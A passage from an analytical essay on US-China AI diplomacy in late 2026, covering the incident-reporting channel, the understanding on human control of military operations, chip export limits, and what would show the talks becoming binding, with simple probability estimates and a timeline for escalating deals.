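Officials spent the autumn talking about the channel more than building it. On 10 or 11 November, Bessent told an audience that the two countries were setting it up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he expected the dialogue to advance in Shenzhen. A week later, the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

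Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV reports that China's account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, and that the United States had yet to publish its own. The next day, Trump announced that they were "going to do some joint guardrails". He didn't explain what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It isn't clear from public reports whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue.

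The most specific outcome was the understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Bessent said it applied to any "major military operation", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account called for keeping AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

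In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the new understanding covers more kinds of operation, but the obligations have not grown much because neither government has published rules or a way to check compliance.

Restrictions moved faster over the same period. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The dialogue did not prevent this, and Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

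### How far this is from a binding commitment

A binding commitment would need terms both governments accepted in writing, a way to check compliance, and consequences for breaking the terms. So far, the public has seen only separate national accounts and some remarks by officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but another friendly meeting would be weak evidence that the agreements are growing, since the two leaders have already met three times this year.

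Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that both governments want the talks to lead to real limits. The leaders are likely to keep meeting either way, perhaps with a 90% chance if the governments are serious and 80% if they are not, so the next meeting should raise the observer's estimate only to about 33%. Telling a rival about an accident it would never have discovered is stronger evidence. If the chance of that is 40% for serious governments and 5% for the rest, a single disclosure raises the estimate to about 77%.

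In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant who attended a business summit in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build trust. It may, but the easiest steps for building trust are also the ones a government would take if it had no intention of going further.

A written definition of an incident, with a reporting deadline, would be a modest sign of growth. A US law requiring companies to report incidents to the government would be a stronger sign, because the administration would have to put political effort into it and the companies would probably object. The clearest sign would be an agreement to announce large training runs in advance. That is the next step after an incident channel on the scale leading to a merger, and the first that would require each side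 to give up something its rival could use.

The channel also has to stay open during disputes. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A working group on military crisis communication met for the first time this November, but the Pentagon gave no details of what the group had agreed. If the trade truce lapses in January and officials keep talking about AI incidents, that would be better evidence of a lasting agreement than anything the leaders announce in Miami.

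Even steady growth may be too slow. Suppose the two countries move up the scale of deals one step at a time, starting with the incident channel in September 2026. At 18 months a step, they would announce training runs in March 2028, limit computing power in September 2029 and divide future resources in March 2031, two months before A stops accepting an even split in the slow timeline. At two years a step, about the gap between Biden's and Trump's understandings with Xi, they would reach that last step 16 months too late. In the fast timeline, A would stop accepting an even split before the second step at either pace.
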